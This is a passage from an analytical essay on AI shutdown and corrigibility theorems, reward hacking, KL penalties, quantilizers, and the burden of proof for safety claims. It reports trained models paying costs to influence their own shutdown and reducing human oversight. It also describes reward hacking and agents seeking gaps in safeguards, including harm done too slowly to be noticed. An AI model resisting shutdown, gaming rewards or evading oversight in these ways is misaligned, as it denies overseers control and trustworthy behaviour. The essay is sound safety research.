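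With two rounds, two trajectory lengths and λ = 0.9, an agent that always collects the best coins earns 1 in the first round. In the second, it earns 0.95 if it repeats its first choice and 1.05 if it switches. Always choosing the long trajectory therefore earns 1.95 in total. Switching would earn more, but the agent can't remember its first choice, so the best it can do is choose between the lengths at random with equal probability, which earns just over 2 on average.

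Thornley and colleagues proved that every policy that maximizes this reward over more than one round is fully neutral between lengths and collects as much as possible within each length. Like the 2021 power-seeking theorem, this result is about optimal policies. Cullen and colleagues set out to test whether a trained system comes close to an optimal policy and stays close in new situations.

### Does the neutrality carry over?

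Cullen and colleagues trained neural networks on 976 gridworlds and tested them on 200 others. They measured neutrality on a scale where 1 means an even split between two lengths. Ordinary agents scored 0, and agents trained with the new reward scored about 0.75, or a split of roughly 79 to 21. The new agents were also better at collecting the coins available in the time they had, scoring 0.74, compared with 0.67 or 0.64 for ordinary agents. Cullen and colleagues suspect that random choice kept the new agents from memorizing the training worlds.

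The same method made a small language model almost perfectly neutral in multiple-choice versions of the task. In another test, models could gain reward by influencing a human overseer in a way that reduced human oversight. A model with ordinary training did so in 91% of cases, and the neutral model did so in 47%.

The updated version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* reports a harder test on two larger models. The models were trained only on choices between guaranteed outcomes. In the test, they could pay a cost to make a later shutdown more likely, and paying always raised the expected score. The first two columns of figures give the average probability each model assigned to paying, and the last two give the share of prompts on which paying was its most likely choice.

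| Model | Probability before | Probability after | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 62% | 30% | 59% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42% | 23% | 53% | 0% |

This is evidence that the step from POST to Neutrality holds in trained models, which the proof did not guarantee. Randomness cannot explain the result, since a more random model would have moved toward 50% and both models moved to well below it. But Neutrality requires that the agent never accept a loss to influence shutdown, and the trained models still put a probability of 23% to 30% on doing so. A system that made this choice many times would probably accept the loss at least once. Llama also became reluctant to influence shutdown in a control test where doing so was better whether shutdown came early or late, so it had learned a cruder rule than the intended one.

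The models chose from short lists of written options, and the researchers name larger environments and computer-based tasks as the next step. They also acknowledge that POST, which is meant as a failsafe for agents that learn the wrong goals, would not work as one if robust neutrality is as hard to train as the right goals. Thornley expects neutrality to be easier to train, because developers can observe a trajectory's length exactly and so reward it accurately.

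Successors are a problem here too, because POST alone does not guarantee that an agent won't create other agents, as a comment below the updated version concedes. However, exact copies would also be neutral, and a neutral agent would not give anything up to hide what it was creating, so people would have a better chance of noticing.

### How large is the safety tax?

A safety tax is the performance lost by making a system safer. Thorstad objects that the tax on a neutral agent can grow without limit. Suppose a short trajectory contains 2 coins and a long one contains 100. An ordinary agent presses the delay button and collects 100, while a neutral agent chooses at random and averages 51. If the long trajectory contained a million coins, the neutral agent would still choose the short one half the time.

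With two lengths, an agent that chooses evenly loses at most half of what it could have earned. With twenty lengths, only one of which offers much reward, it would lose almost 95%. The training measure leaves out this loss because it compares the agent's result only with the best result for the length it chose. Thorstad compares the neutral agent to someone who reasons that, whether or not they go to jail, they will be better off not having paid their taxes. This reasoning ignores that not paying makes jail more likely.

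Cullen and colleagues accept that their measure differs from ordinary usefulness, but they point to Thornley's argument that, outside simple gridworlds, a neutral agent behaves like a capable one that takes its chances of shutdown as given. They plan to test this argument. People can also supply the missing preference by keeping the agent running when a longer run is worth having. This seems a good answer for an assistant whose operators decide when it stops, but it is a poor one for a job in which the agent has to keep itself going, as a machine on a remote site might. In the table about blocking the button, the loss is the difference between 7.4 and 3.6, and most operators would want to accept it.

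### Why staying near a base policy resembles quantilizing

No major developer is known to train quantilizers, but many language models have gone through training with a similar restraint, a penalty deducted from the reward for straying from a base model. The usual measure of distance is the KL divergence, the average over the new model's outputs of log(π/π₀), where π is an output's probability under the new model and π₀ its probability under the base. If β is the strength of the penalty and r is the reward, the best policy is

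π(x) = π₀(x) × e^(r(x)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) derives this result and treats the training as an update of the base model's beliefs. Like a quantilizer, the new policy favors high-scoring actions from the base distribution and never takes an action whose base probability is zero. The delivery company's plans show the difference.

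| Plan | Dispatcher | Proxy score | Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | KL penalty, β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat yesterday's routes | 60% | 0 | 0 | 20% |
| Swap two drivers | 30% | 2 | 0 | 27% |
| Regroup the stops | 9% | 5 | 90% | 36% |
| Cancel the drivers' breaks | 1% | 8 | 10% | 18% |
| Hack the traffic lights | 0 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

If a bug raises the score for canceling breaks from 8 to 80, the quantilizer still cancels them 10% of the time, but the agent with the KL penalty cancels them almost every time. A KL penalty therefore gives a guarantee like the quantilizer's only if the proxy score is bounded. If scores differ by at most 8 and β is 2, no action becomes more than e⁴ (about 55) times as likely as before.

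The formula also implies that the best policy still gives some probability to every bad output the base model can produce. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) concludes from this that near the end of training, developers who want fewer bad outputs must accept a lower return, which is another safety tax.

### Rare, enormous errors

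*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that whether a KL penalty can work depends on the size of rare errors. The paper divides the proxy reward into true value and error. The error is heavy-tailed if the probability of very large values falls more slowly than exponentially.

Suppose an agent produces outputs with a huge error slightly more often to raise its average proxy reward by 10. If the probability of such an output rises from its base value p to α, the KL divergence is roughly α × log(α/p).

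| Size of error | New probability | KL cost if p = 1/size² (heavy tail) | KL cost if p = e^(−size) (light tail) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.09 | 10 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.00016 | 10 |

With a heavy tail, the divergence from the base model needed for the same gain approaches zero as the errors get larger. The agent can earn unlimited proxy reward while staying almost identical to the base model, and its true value need not improve at all. With a light tail, the required divergence stays near 10. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the errors are also independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty raises true value without limit.

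Kwa and colleagues then looked at two reward models, the systems that score outputs in this kind of training. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, so the condition for the failure theorem did not seem to hold. When they searched for inputs with unusually high scores, using the highest-scoring one they found 1% of the time would have added about 13 units of KL divergence and raised the average score by less than 0.03. The reassuring theorem does not quite apply either, because they think that errors in practice are probably not independent of true value. They conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why this kind of training has worked as well as it has.

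### When a proxy stops tracking the goal

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) note in *Correlated Proxies* that designers choose a proxy because it correlates with the true reward in the behavior they have in mind. For example, faster average speeds usually mean shorter commutes. But when the researchers trained self-driving cars in a simulator to raise the average speed, the cars blocked the on-ramps, which kept highway traffic flowing freely but left everyone on the ramps stuck.

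Let r be the correlation between proxy and true reward under the base policy, and measure gains over that policy in standard deviations. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

The χ² divergence is based on a ratio: how often the new policy produces a given situation and action, divided by how often the base policy does. The divergence is the average of this ratio over the situations and actions that the new policy produces, minus 1. It rises much faster than KL divergence when the new policy does things the base policy almost never did.

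The theorem also applies to a quantilizer that makes a single choice, for which χ² is 1/q − 1. Suppose the correlation is 0.9 and proxy scores follow a bell curve. With q = 0.1, the proxy gain is 1.75 and the square-root term is 1.31, so the true gain is at least (1.75 − 1.31)/0.9, or about 0.5. With q = 0.01, the proxy gain rises to 2.67 but the square-root term rises to 4.34, so the lower bound is negative and no longer guarantees an improvement. Unlike the original quantilizer theorem, this one assumes a good proxy, which allows it to guarantee an improvement, but only when optimization is gentle.

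Laidlaw and colleagues compared penalties in five environments. The table gives the true reward, where higher is better.

| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on situations and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
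| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

Without a penalty, every agent did worse than the base policy. Both penalties prevented this, but the usual one, which applies to changes in actions, brought no real improvement in the pandemic and insulin tasks. Giving slightly less insulin each time is a small change in action, yet it eventually takes a patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. A penalty on changes in the situations an agent reaches accounts for this. Quantilizers that choose one action at a time have the same weakness as the action penalty. For a chatbot that gives a single reply, the two ways of measuring distance are equivalent.

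These are good results for mild optimization, but the figures come from the best of several penalty strengths, which the experimenters could identify because they knew the true reward. Developers usually don't know it, although the theorem suggests a penalty strength if they can estimate the correlation.

### A base policy that only imitates people

So far the base policy has been something the designers trust. In practice it is often a model that predicts what trusted people would do. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that this changes the guarantee. Suppose a person would never take a certain action, but the model has too little data to rule it out and gives it a probability of one in 1,000. The model is still an excellent predictor. An agent that copies the model exactly has a KL divergence of zero from it but an infinite divergence from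 the person, because the agent sometimes takes the action the person never would.

The problem is worst in new situations. A careful predictor has to assign some probability to the hypothesis that people will behave as they always have until some unprecedented event, and will then pursue the agent's reward as well as possible. All past data fit this hypothesis, so more data of the same kind cannot refute it. If describing it takes 100 bits more than describing ordinary behavior, an agent that acts on it after the event has a KL divergence from the predictor of at most about 100 bits over its whole lifetime. Cohen and colleagues prove that this divergence doesn't depend directly on how much safe behavior the predictor has seen. More data helps only by making simple unprecedented events rarer, which happens extremely slowly.

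The predictor in this proof is idealized and no computer could run it, so it is as far from a real language model as the optimal agents in the power-seeking theorems are. Cohen and colleagues therefore fine-tuned a language model, Mixtral, with a KL penalty. The base model rarely gave simple behaviors very low probability, and the agent exploited this. The researchers describe the result as bad but not catastrophic. They say the experiment supports most steps of their argument, but not the claim that policies close to the maximum reward are simple. As a remedy, they propose a predictor that asks for help when it is uncertain, but nobody can yet run one at scale.

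### Training without the penalty

Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2024 that all leading language models used a KL penalty. Some developers have since dropped it. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) cites two training recipes from 2025 that omit the penalty for tasks in which a fixed rule checks the answer, partly because it slows learning. Models trained this way have less in common with a quantilizer than models trained with the penalty.

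Ackermann and colleagues propose a different restraint, a penalty on the size of the gradient, which measures how steeply the expected reward changes as training adjusts the model. They argue that a model often exploits its reward by finding a sharp peak, where a small change in the output, such as its formatting, produces a large change in the score. The penalty steers training toward flatter regions. In one experiment, a small model learned math from scores given by another language model. The gradient grew sharply just as the small model began to exploit the judge's scoring and the small model's true accuracy collapsed. The penalty prevented this. It also did better than a KL penalty across their other experiments, including training on human preferences.

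They also found that a KL penalty works better if developers periodically replace its base model with a more recent one, which also leads to flatter regions. This weakens the success of KL penalties as evidence for quantilizers, since a model trained this way can drift far from its starting policy. Some of the benefit may come from smoother training rather than closeness to trusted behavior.

The supporting proof assumes continuous actions and a true reward that changes gradually, but language models do not choose from a continuous range. If the proof carries over to them, the method should help most against errors like the thin spike that Cross and colleagues added to human values. Ackermann and colleagues do not show that the method avoids regions where the proxy is flat but wrong, such as when a judge consistently overrates confident answers.

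## Should proofs of safety bear a heavier burden than proofs of failure?

Proofs of safety should bear a heavier burden when people decide whether to use a system, because wrongly trusting it may do far more harm than wrongly holding it back. But this difference in stakes does not make a safety theorem weaker evidence than a failure theorem, so it does not refute the first premise of the symmetry argument, which is only about evidence.

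### One failure in a million

A safe system has to behave acceptably in every situation it meets, so a single bad situation may be enough for a failure. Suppose a system has a one-in-a-million chance of failing in each situation and meets ten million independent situations. On average it will fail ten times, and its chance of never failing is about one in 22,000.

Ordinary testing would probably miss the problem. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out that developers typically test a model on hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. A test of 1,000 queries would miss a one-in-a-million failure 99.9% of the time. If query i has a probability pᵢ of producing the bad behavior, the chance of at least one failure in n queries is

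1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

Developers can estimate these probabilities by sampling many answers to each test query, even if most answers are harmless. Jones and colleagues found the highest probabilities grow predictably with the number of queries. They used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, and their forecasts about dangerous chemical and biological information were within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. Developers can therefore anticipate some rare failures and fix them before release. However, the method assumes test queries and real queries come from the same distribution.

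The calculation about ten million situations also assumes that failures are independent. Suppose instead that the system has a one-in-a-million chance of containing a flaw that makes it fail everywhere, and that without this flaw it never fails. The chance of any failure is then one in a million, however many situations the system meets. Layered safeguards, however, are less effective when their failures share a cause. Three safeguards that each miss one attack in 100 let through one in a million if they fail independently, but one in 100 if they all miss the same attacks. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) argues that the value of layering depends on this correlation.

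Even frequent failures matter little if each is small and people can correct them. Christiano makes this reply precise in *Low stakes alignment*. A setting is low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much, so that only average behavior counts. Developers keep retraining the system on the situations it actually meets, and it adapts before the losses add up. Christiano's goal is for the total loss over T decisions, compared with an aligned system, to be at most on the order of

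ρ × k × √T

Here ρ is the most that one decision can matter, and k is the number of decisions the system makes before retraining catches up. With ρ = 1 and k = 100, the loss over a million decisions is on the order of 100,000, or 0.1 per decision. Over 100 million decisions, the loss per decision falls to about 0.01. If a single decision could destroy everything of value, the bound would guarantee nothing.

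Christiano acknowledges that the usual proof of such a bound does not cover neural networks. The argument also depends on an objective that scores decisions correctly. Without one, a situation could get worse through thousands of small changes that people do not understand.

The reply fails if an error destroys the means of correcting it. *Irretrievability or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (Yudkowsky, 2026) gives the example of the Viking 1 lander on Mars. In 1982, engineers sent it new battery software that accidentally overwrote the software for pointing its antenna, and they never regained contact. Yudkowsky argues that artificial superintelligence (ASI) poses the same kind of problem, because developers can safely experiment only on systems too weak to kill everyone and then have to apply what they learn to systems that could.

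Comments on the post quote earlier replies from Christiano and others, who say developers can learn a lot from less serious failures. Yudkowsky agrees they can learn something but doubts it will be enough. One commenter sees this as a disagreement about quantities, which the post's arguments cannot settle. That seems right, and the theorems do not settle it either.

A prediction of catastrophe also requires more than one failure. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad sets out Carlsmith's argument for such a prediction as six claims:

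1. By 2070, it will be possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents.
2. People will have strong incentives to build them.
3. Aligned agents will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some misaligned agents will seek power over humans in high-impact ways.
5. This will scale to the disempowerment of humanity.
6. That will be an existential catastrophe.

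If each claim has an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all six are true is about 26%. Thorstad thinks a theorem about avoiding shutdown mainly supports the claim about disempowerment, because it counters the objection that people could switch off an agent that was seeking power. So it is much harder to show that an agent is safe in every situation than to show that it fails at least once, but the difference is smaller when the alternative is showing that it causes a catastrophe.

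### Does the agent look for the gaps?

The calculation about ten million situations treats them as arriving at random. A capable agent chooses its actions, so it may seek out the rare case in which a safeguard fails. Suppose one plan in a million gets around a safeguard, and such plans score higher than all others. An agent that picks a plan at random gets around the safeguard one time in a million, but an agent that examines ten million random plans and picks the best gets around it more than 99.99% of the time.

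*AI safety mindset* compares the design of very capable AI to cryptography, where designers assume that an intelligent adversary will look for any flaw. MIRI's *AI Risk and the Security Mindset* similarly criticizes researchers for often asking how a solution will work instead of how it will fail.

A skeptic in *Where does adversarial pressure come from* grants that a misaligned superintelligence would exploit any specification, but asks why we would have one in the first place. This is a good question about agents whose objectives favor the safe action. For example, the agent in the off-switch game waits because waiting scores highest, so it would still wait if it searched more thoroughly for the best plan.

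However, an agent does not have to be hostile to find a gap. An error in the objective and a search strong enough to reach it are sufficient. The simulated cars learned to block the on-ramps because doing so raised the proxy reward. The search argument is therefore strongest against safeguards that restrict an agent whose objective rewards getting around them. It is weaker against designs that remove that reward, if training produces the objective the designers intended.

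Some safety theorems already allow for a strong search. For example, one bound limits how often a quantilizer picks a plan that beats the safeguard, however high such plans score. The 2021 power-seeking theorem assumes an agent that finds an optimal policy, so anyone who doubts that real systems search that thoroughly has a reason to discount both that theorem and the search argument.

### A reason for caution

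Suppose a company gains 10 by deploying a safe system, loses 1,000 by deploying an unsafe one, and neither gains nor loses anything by holding a system back. If there is a 5% chance that the system is unsafe, deploying it has an expected value of 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 1,000 = −40.5, so the company should hold it back even though it is probably safe. The company should deploy the system only if the chance that it is unsafe is below about 1%.

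If an unsafe system would cost only 20, deploying it would be worth 8.5. The decision changes even though the evidence and the 5% are the same in both cases. The stakes do not always favor caution. If a safe system were worth 1,000, perhaps because it would find a cure for a disease, and an unsafe one still cost 1,000, the company should deploy it unless it was more likely than not to be unsafe.

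High stakes are also a reason to check more carefully. With a perfect test, the company would deploy the system only if it was safe, which is worth 9.5 on average. The test itself is worth 9.5 to the company if deploying an unsafe system would cause a loss of 1,000, but only 1 if the loss would be 20. People can therefore have good reason to examine a safety proof more closely than a failure proof. If they find no errors in the safety proof, they should be more confident in it than in a failure proof that has had less scrutiny.

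Regulators can turn this caution into a rule about who must supply the evidence. *Shifting the burden of proof* argues that companies should prove their models safe, and that nobody should assume a model is safe just because evaluators found no evidence of danger. The second point holds for rare failures, since a model that fails on one in a million queries will almost always pass a test of 1,000.

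A heavier burden need not require perfection. *Affirmative safety* (2024) cites the rule that nuclear reactor designers must show that they expect core damage less than once in 10,000 years. A fleet of 400 reactors exactly at that limit would average one such event every 25 years. By contrast, a commenter on *Shifting the burden of proof* says that superintelligent AI needs "100% perfect, 0 failure modes" alignment. No theorem about a model could show that a real system meets this standard, because the system might violate the theorem's assumptions. Someone might still use the standard to decide whether to deploy a system, but using it to decide what to believe would mean ignoring every safety result.

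### Will anyone choose the safe design?

After someone proves that a safe design exists, researchers still have to find a version that works in practice, and developers have to build it correctly and then choose to use it despite its safety tax. If the chances of these three steps are 80%, 80% and 50%, each given the ones before it, the chance of all three is 32%.

Developers may have commercial reasons to pay the safety tax. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) partly accepts that safety will become critical to usefulness as AI systems act more independently, but argues that markets and other human institutions adapt too slowly for us to rely on them alone. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* lists low willingness to pay the tax as a failure mode. Several safeguards could easily share this failure mode, since a company under pressure to cut costs might drop the expensive ones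 all at once.

Marklund and colleagues give a reason to expect that making a system safer will make it less capable. They describe two common ways to limit how hard a system optimizes: keeping it close to a base policy and stopping its training early. Both can reduce risk, but they also limit how much value the system can produce. They call reducing risk without losing capability an important open problem. Developers who dropped the KL penalty partly to speed up learning were avoiding a loss of this kind.

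These are good reasons to doubt that an existence proof will lead to safer systems, but they do not show that systems built without it will be dangerous. In the example above, the remaining 68% is not the probability of a disaster, because ordinary training might also produce systems that shut down on request. In the experiments with a signature check, current models almost always complied, although nobody had built them as quantilizers or given them a compensating term. The argument that they will be dangerous therefore needs separate evidence about what ordinary training produces, which the power-seeking theorems also lack.

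### Is one good design enough?

Designers do not choose objectives at random, so a safe design can be very rare among the possibilities and still be the one they use. Most strings of characters are not working computer programs, but programmers write working programs every day. If one objective in a million led to deference, about 20 informative yes-or-no choices would be enough to pick it out, since 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. Thorstad similarly argues that theorems that assume almost nothing about designers show at most that designers should use some judgment.

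A general difficulty can leave room for a particular solution. Nayebi's *From barriers to alignment to the first formal corrigibility* reports proofs that aligning AI to "all human values" is intractable and that limited agents in large environments will inevitably do some reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in a reward. Nayebi then argues that corrigibility belongs to a "narrow sliver" of objectives to which the main limit does not apply. Someone who wants a corrigible system can aim for those objectives, no matter how many others fail.

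But designers can make the 20 choices only if they can tell good candidates from bad ones. If an agent that would resist shutdown behaves in every test like one that would defer, testing can't help them choose between the two. They would need another source of information, such as a reliable way to examine the agents' internal workings.

One workable design may also not be enough if several developers could each cause a catastrophe. If there are 20 such developers, and each independently has a 95% chance of using the safe design, the chance that all of them use it is about 36%. If people can recover from a failure, though, developers who didn't use the safe design can copy it afterward. So the designer-choice argument is a good reason not to infer danger from the fact that most objectives are bad, but it does not show that designers will succeed.

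### Can developers patch the threat?

Thorstad also argues that a threat is not durable if developers can easily fix it. We could prove that a certain agent would cause harm and still learn little about the future, because nobody would leave the agent in that form.

One example is the universe made of bits, in which an agent strips the human region of resources to use them elsewhere. Thorstad suggests having the agent estimate the probability γ (not the discount rate here) that humans would judge an act morally non-catastrophic. The designers could multiply each act's utility by γ or γ², or make the agent ignore acts whose γ is below some threshold. The table uses invented numbers to show what this could achieve.

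| Act | Utility | γ | Utility × γ | Utility × γ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use spare resources elsewhere | 8 | 0.99 | 7.9 | 7.8 |
| Strip the human region | 100 | 0.10 | 10 | 1 |
| Strip it too slowly for people to notice | 90 | 0.95 | 85.5 | 81.2 |

If the agent had only the first two options, multiplying by γ would not stop it from stripping the region, but multiplying by γ² would. A threshold of 0.9 would rule out open stripping no matter how much utility it offered. But slow stripping passes every version of the test, because γ measures how people would judge an action, and they would misjudge this one.

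*Nearest unblocked strategy* describes the general problem that when designers block one bad strategy, a maximizer moves to the best one that remains. According to *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, the replacement is often as close as possible to the banned strategy. The first article argues that human values are too complex for a handful of patches to convey, so the problem returns each time the agent gains new options.

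Experiments with Go programs show how hard patching can be. *Beyond the Board* reports that new attacks could overcome all three defenses it tested. An existing attack, after further training, also beat a target that used a vision transformer, a type of neural network. These results show that a defense can fail against an opponent trained to defeat it. They are weaker evidence about an AI system's own behavior, because the Go programs were not trying to get around their own defenses.

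Marklund and colleagues point out that designers can patch single failures but cannot list them all in advance. This is a strong objection to fixing failures one at a time, but it does not rule out a general remedy, such as limiting how hard the agent optimizes, which Marklund and colleagues recommend.

Patches can also cover more than the case that prompted them. A commenter on *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* says that the people who patch today's chatbots know their systems well enough to write "semi-general" patches. If a system has 1,000 loopholes and each patch closes half of those that remain, ten patches leave about one loophole, whereas closing them one at a time would take 1,000 patches. Either way, developers have to survive the failures that reveal the loopholes, so patching is not a good plan for failures that nobody can correct.

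Safety results should pass the same test. If small changes can remove a threat, they may also remove a guarantee. In the hotel example, a slight chance of error removes the guarantee for the confident assistant. Thorstad grants that a few demonstrated threats might help us see how many others could arise, but says this needs an argument based on the theorems' mathematical content. By the same standard, one agent that defers does not show that many similar designs would defer.

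### How far should a theorem move us?

A proved theorem is true whatever real AI systems are like, so its truth alone tells us nothing about them. It may still be informative that researchers found it when they set out to model real systems. Bayes' rule gives the effect of this evidence on a claim about the real world:

odds after = odds before × (chance of finding the theorem if the claim is true) / (chance of finding it if the claim is false)

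Researchers can often adjust a model until it produces an interesting result, so they might find a theorem of a given kind whether or not the real-world claim is true. They have less freedom if they first measure trained systems and commit to assumptions that match the measurements. The following numbers are invented, and each claim starts with a 50% probability of being true.

| Claim about the real world | How researchers choose the model | Chance of finding the theorem if true | Chance if false | Odds multiplied by | New probability |
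|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training produces agents that resist shutdown | Freely | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.06 | 51% |
| Developers can train an agent that reliably defers | Freely | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.06 | 51% |
| Ordinary training produces agents that resist shutdown | From measurements | 0.60 | 0.20 | 3 | 75% |
| Developers can train an agent that reliably defers | From measurements | 0.60 | 0.20 | 3 | 75% |

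The calculation treats safety theorems and failure theorems alike. Someone who gives a failure theorem more weight than a safety theorem has to explain why the two chances are further apart for the failure theorem. Dreamland suggests that they are close together for the original power-seeking theorem, because changing the modeled environment reverses the theorem's practical implication. The many variants of the off-switch game suggest something similar about the original deference theorem.

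Both claims in the table can be true, since developers might be able to train a deferring agent but not do so. Evidence for one is therefore not necessarily evidence against the other. Two theorems cancel out only if they bear on the same claim. For instance, if a safety theorem triples the odds that a particular system will shut down on request and a failure theorem divides them by three, the odds don't change.

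Several theorems on the same side may add less evidence than they seem to. Two independent results that each tripled the odds of a claim would raise its probability from 50% to 90%. But suppose the second result extends the first, and researchers who had the first would find the second with probability 0.9 if the claim were true and 0.8 if it were false. Together the two results would then raise the probability to only 77%. This matters for the power-seeking theorems, which share the idea of swapping rewards, and for the deference results that build on the off-switch game.

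If engineers can check a theorem's assumptions directly, they can be at least as confident in its conclusion as in those assumptions, so they don't need to estimate how likely researchers were to find the theorem.

Two theorems of equal evidential weight can affect a decision differently. Suppose the company gains 10 from deploying a safe system and loses 1,000 from deploying an unsafe one. It should then deploy only if it is at least 99% sure that the system is safe. If it starts out 50% sure, a safety theorem that triples the odds of safety raises its confidence to 75%, which is still too low to deploy. If it starts out 99.5% sure, an equally strong failure theorem lowers its confidence to about 98.5%, and it should no longer deploy.

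## Why do critics and proponents apply different standards?

Critics and proponents apply different standards mostly because they use theorems for different purposes, expect different things from ordinary training, and worry about different mistakes. In a few cases, people on both sides are simply inconsistent. One way to spot this is to reverse an argument's conclusion and ask whether the reasoning would still seem acceptable. This test uses only what people have written, so it doesn't require guessing their motives.

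### Designs that must work when something breaks

The gap between the two standards is wide in MIRI's work on corrigibility. Soares and colleagues accept, based on earlier "general analysis", that almost all rational agents have a motive to preserve their preferences and therefore to resist correction. They cite Omohundro, Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and a footnote limits the claim to agents that maximize expected utility. But they hold safety proposals to five formal requirements, and they consider failure to produce corrigible agents sufficient reason to abandon a project.

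Before "The Off-Switch Game" appeared, they also doubted that uncertainty about goals would solve the problem. Their example is an agent that maximizes the internal satisfaction of all humans, whose programmers plan to correct it by expressing dissatisfaction. The agent would want to learn whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, but it would still resist if the programmers tried to turn it off to stop it from drugging people. They were also unimpressed by adding penalties for deception, which they compare to fixing a toaster that burns bread by installing a cooler to fight the heater.

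Carey, whose work MIRI funded, later made the demand more precise. Carey grants that some part of any system has to work, but wants that part to be the small, verified shutdown module, even if there are errors elsewhere in the system. MIRI presented this as a need for "additional lines of defense against unintended failures".

It is reasonable to demand that a safeguard work even when other things go wrong. Suppose a system has ten components, each with an independent 1% chance of a critical error. A shutdown button that needs all ten to work fails almost 10% of the time, while one that needs only one fails 1% of the time. Nobody relies on a prediction of failure as a backup, so the prediction does not have to hold when other things go wrong.

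However, the need for a reliable button does not make it more likely that almost all agents resist correction. That claim also depends on an assumption that could be false, since an agent that values obeying its operators enough would not resist. The strict standard is therefore justified for certifying a design, but a more lenient one is not justified for estimating the risk.

Critics hold their own designs to the same strict standard. Soares and colleagues, who included the inventor of utility indifference, proved its shortcomings. MIRI warned that quantilizers are "not a magic bullet" when it announced its own researcher's work on them.

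### From a simple game to safer designs

Proponents of the off-switch game draw encouraging conclusions from a very simple model. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that, like the Prisoner's Dilemma, it stands in for situations that might involve many people and machines, deception and physical coercion. They suggest that, at the extreme, the two players could represent the human race and all AI systems. They expect the qualitative results to generalize and conclude that an appropriate level of uncertainty "leads to safer designs". Russell, one of the game's inventors, sees this kind of deference as a step toward AI that is provably beneficial to people.

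Turner and colleagues express a similar hope about a failure result, expecting future work to extend their theory from optimal policies to the policies that real systems learn. Neither expectation follows from the proofs, so anyone who finds one reasonable and the other far-fetched should be able to name a relevant difference between the models.

"The Off-Switch Game" gives reason for concern as well as reassurance, since it also proves that an agent certain of the human's preferences will defer only to a perfectly rational human. Russell co-wrote the later paper in which private information makes an agent bypass a rational human, so at least one prominent proponent has looked for weaknesses in the result.

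Advice based on a theorem can still go beyond what was proved. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) advises developers not to build AI systems on machine learning models that ignore uncertainty. This is fair, because an agent will defer to people who are not fully rational only if it is uncertain. But uncertainty does not guarantee deference, and the paper leaves open whether designers can find priors that favor it.

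### Thorstad's footnote

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad examines two failure theorems at length and finds that neither supports concern about catastrophe without further assumptions. Thorstad also draws on assistance games, calling them "one standard solution to the shutdown problem", but mentions Neth's objections to them only in a footnote.

The failure side gets some leniency too, so the treatment is less uneven than it looks. Thorstad leaves five of the six assumptions behind Thornley's theorem unchallenged, while noting that other philosophers reject several of them. The assistance game also has a limited role in the argument, showing only how a request can change what an agent expects from continuing.

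Neth's point about misleading answers matters less in the cases that interest Thorstad, because a catastrophe would be so bad. Suppose an agent thinks there is a one-in-10,000 chance that continuing will cause a catastrophe. Continuing is worth 10 if it is safe and −10,000 if it causes a catastrophe, so the agent expects about 9. People would ask it to stop in 90% of the catastrophic cases and, by mistake, in 1% of the safe ones. After a request, the chance of a catastrophe rises to about 0.9% and the expected value of continuing falls to about −79, so the agent stops. It would stop even if people made mistaken requests in 8% of the safe cases. The confident hotel-booking assistant, by contrast, stopped deferring at an error rate slightly over 1%.

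Carey's objection is harder to dismiss. If a sign error made the agent value the catastrophe at +10,000, a request to stop would give it more reason to continue. Thorstad's argument therefore depends on agents caring at least somewhat about what happens to people.

Thorstad treats such concern as the normal result of training and asks anyone who disagrees to defend the opposite assumption. Thorstad's example is snake theft: if a model refuses to take someone's garden snake, it will probably leave an albino snake alone too, even if it has never encountered one. Soares and colleagues start from the opposite default assumption, that a system with mistaken goals has an incentive to resist correction.

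Critics and proponents start from different defaults, so each side thinks the other's theorems need an extra assumption. Both defaults are claims about what training produces, so experiments can test them. Current models rarely ignore genuine shutdown requests, which supports Thorstad's default for ordinary tasks but is weaker evidence about tasks in which a model could gain a great deal by disobeying.

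### Costs of trusting and costs of worrying

Critics and proponents also fear different mistakes. Soares and colleagues fear a capable system that nobody can correct. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad is more concerned about acting on weak arguments. Thorstad cites an international summit on AI risk, a California bill and more than $600 million in funding for the Future of Life Institute, and argues that such concern needs "a correspondingly strong argument". Speculative threats compete with poverty, global health and climate change for money and attention. Thorstad also worries that misdiagnosing the risk could lead developers to take on an unnecessary safety tax.

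These are reasons to ask for more evidence before acting, but not to interpret the same evidence differently. Thorstad's principle should also apply to reassurances about AI safety. If an expensive program to prevent AI catastrophe needs a strong argument, so does a decision to give a powerful system control of something important.

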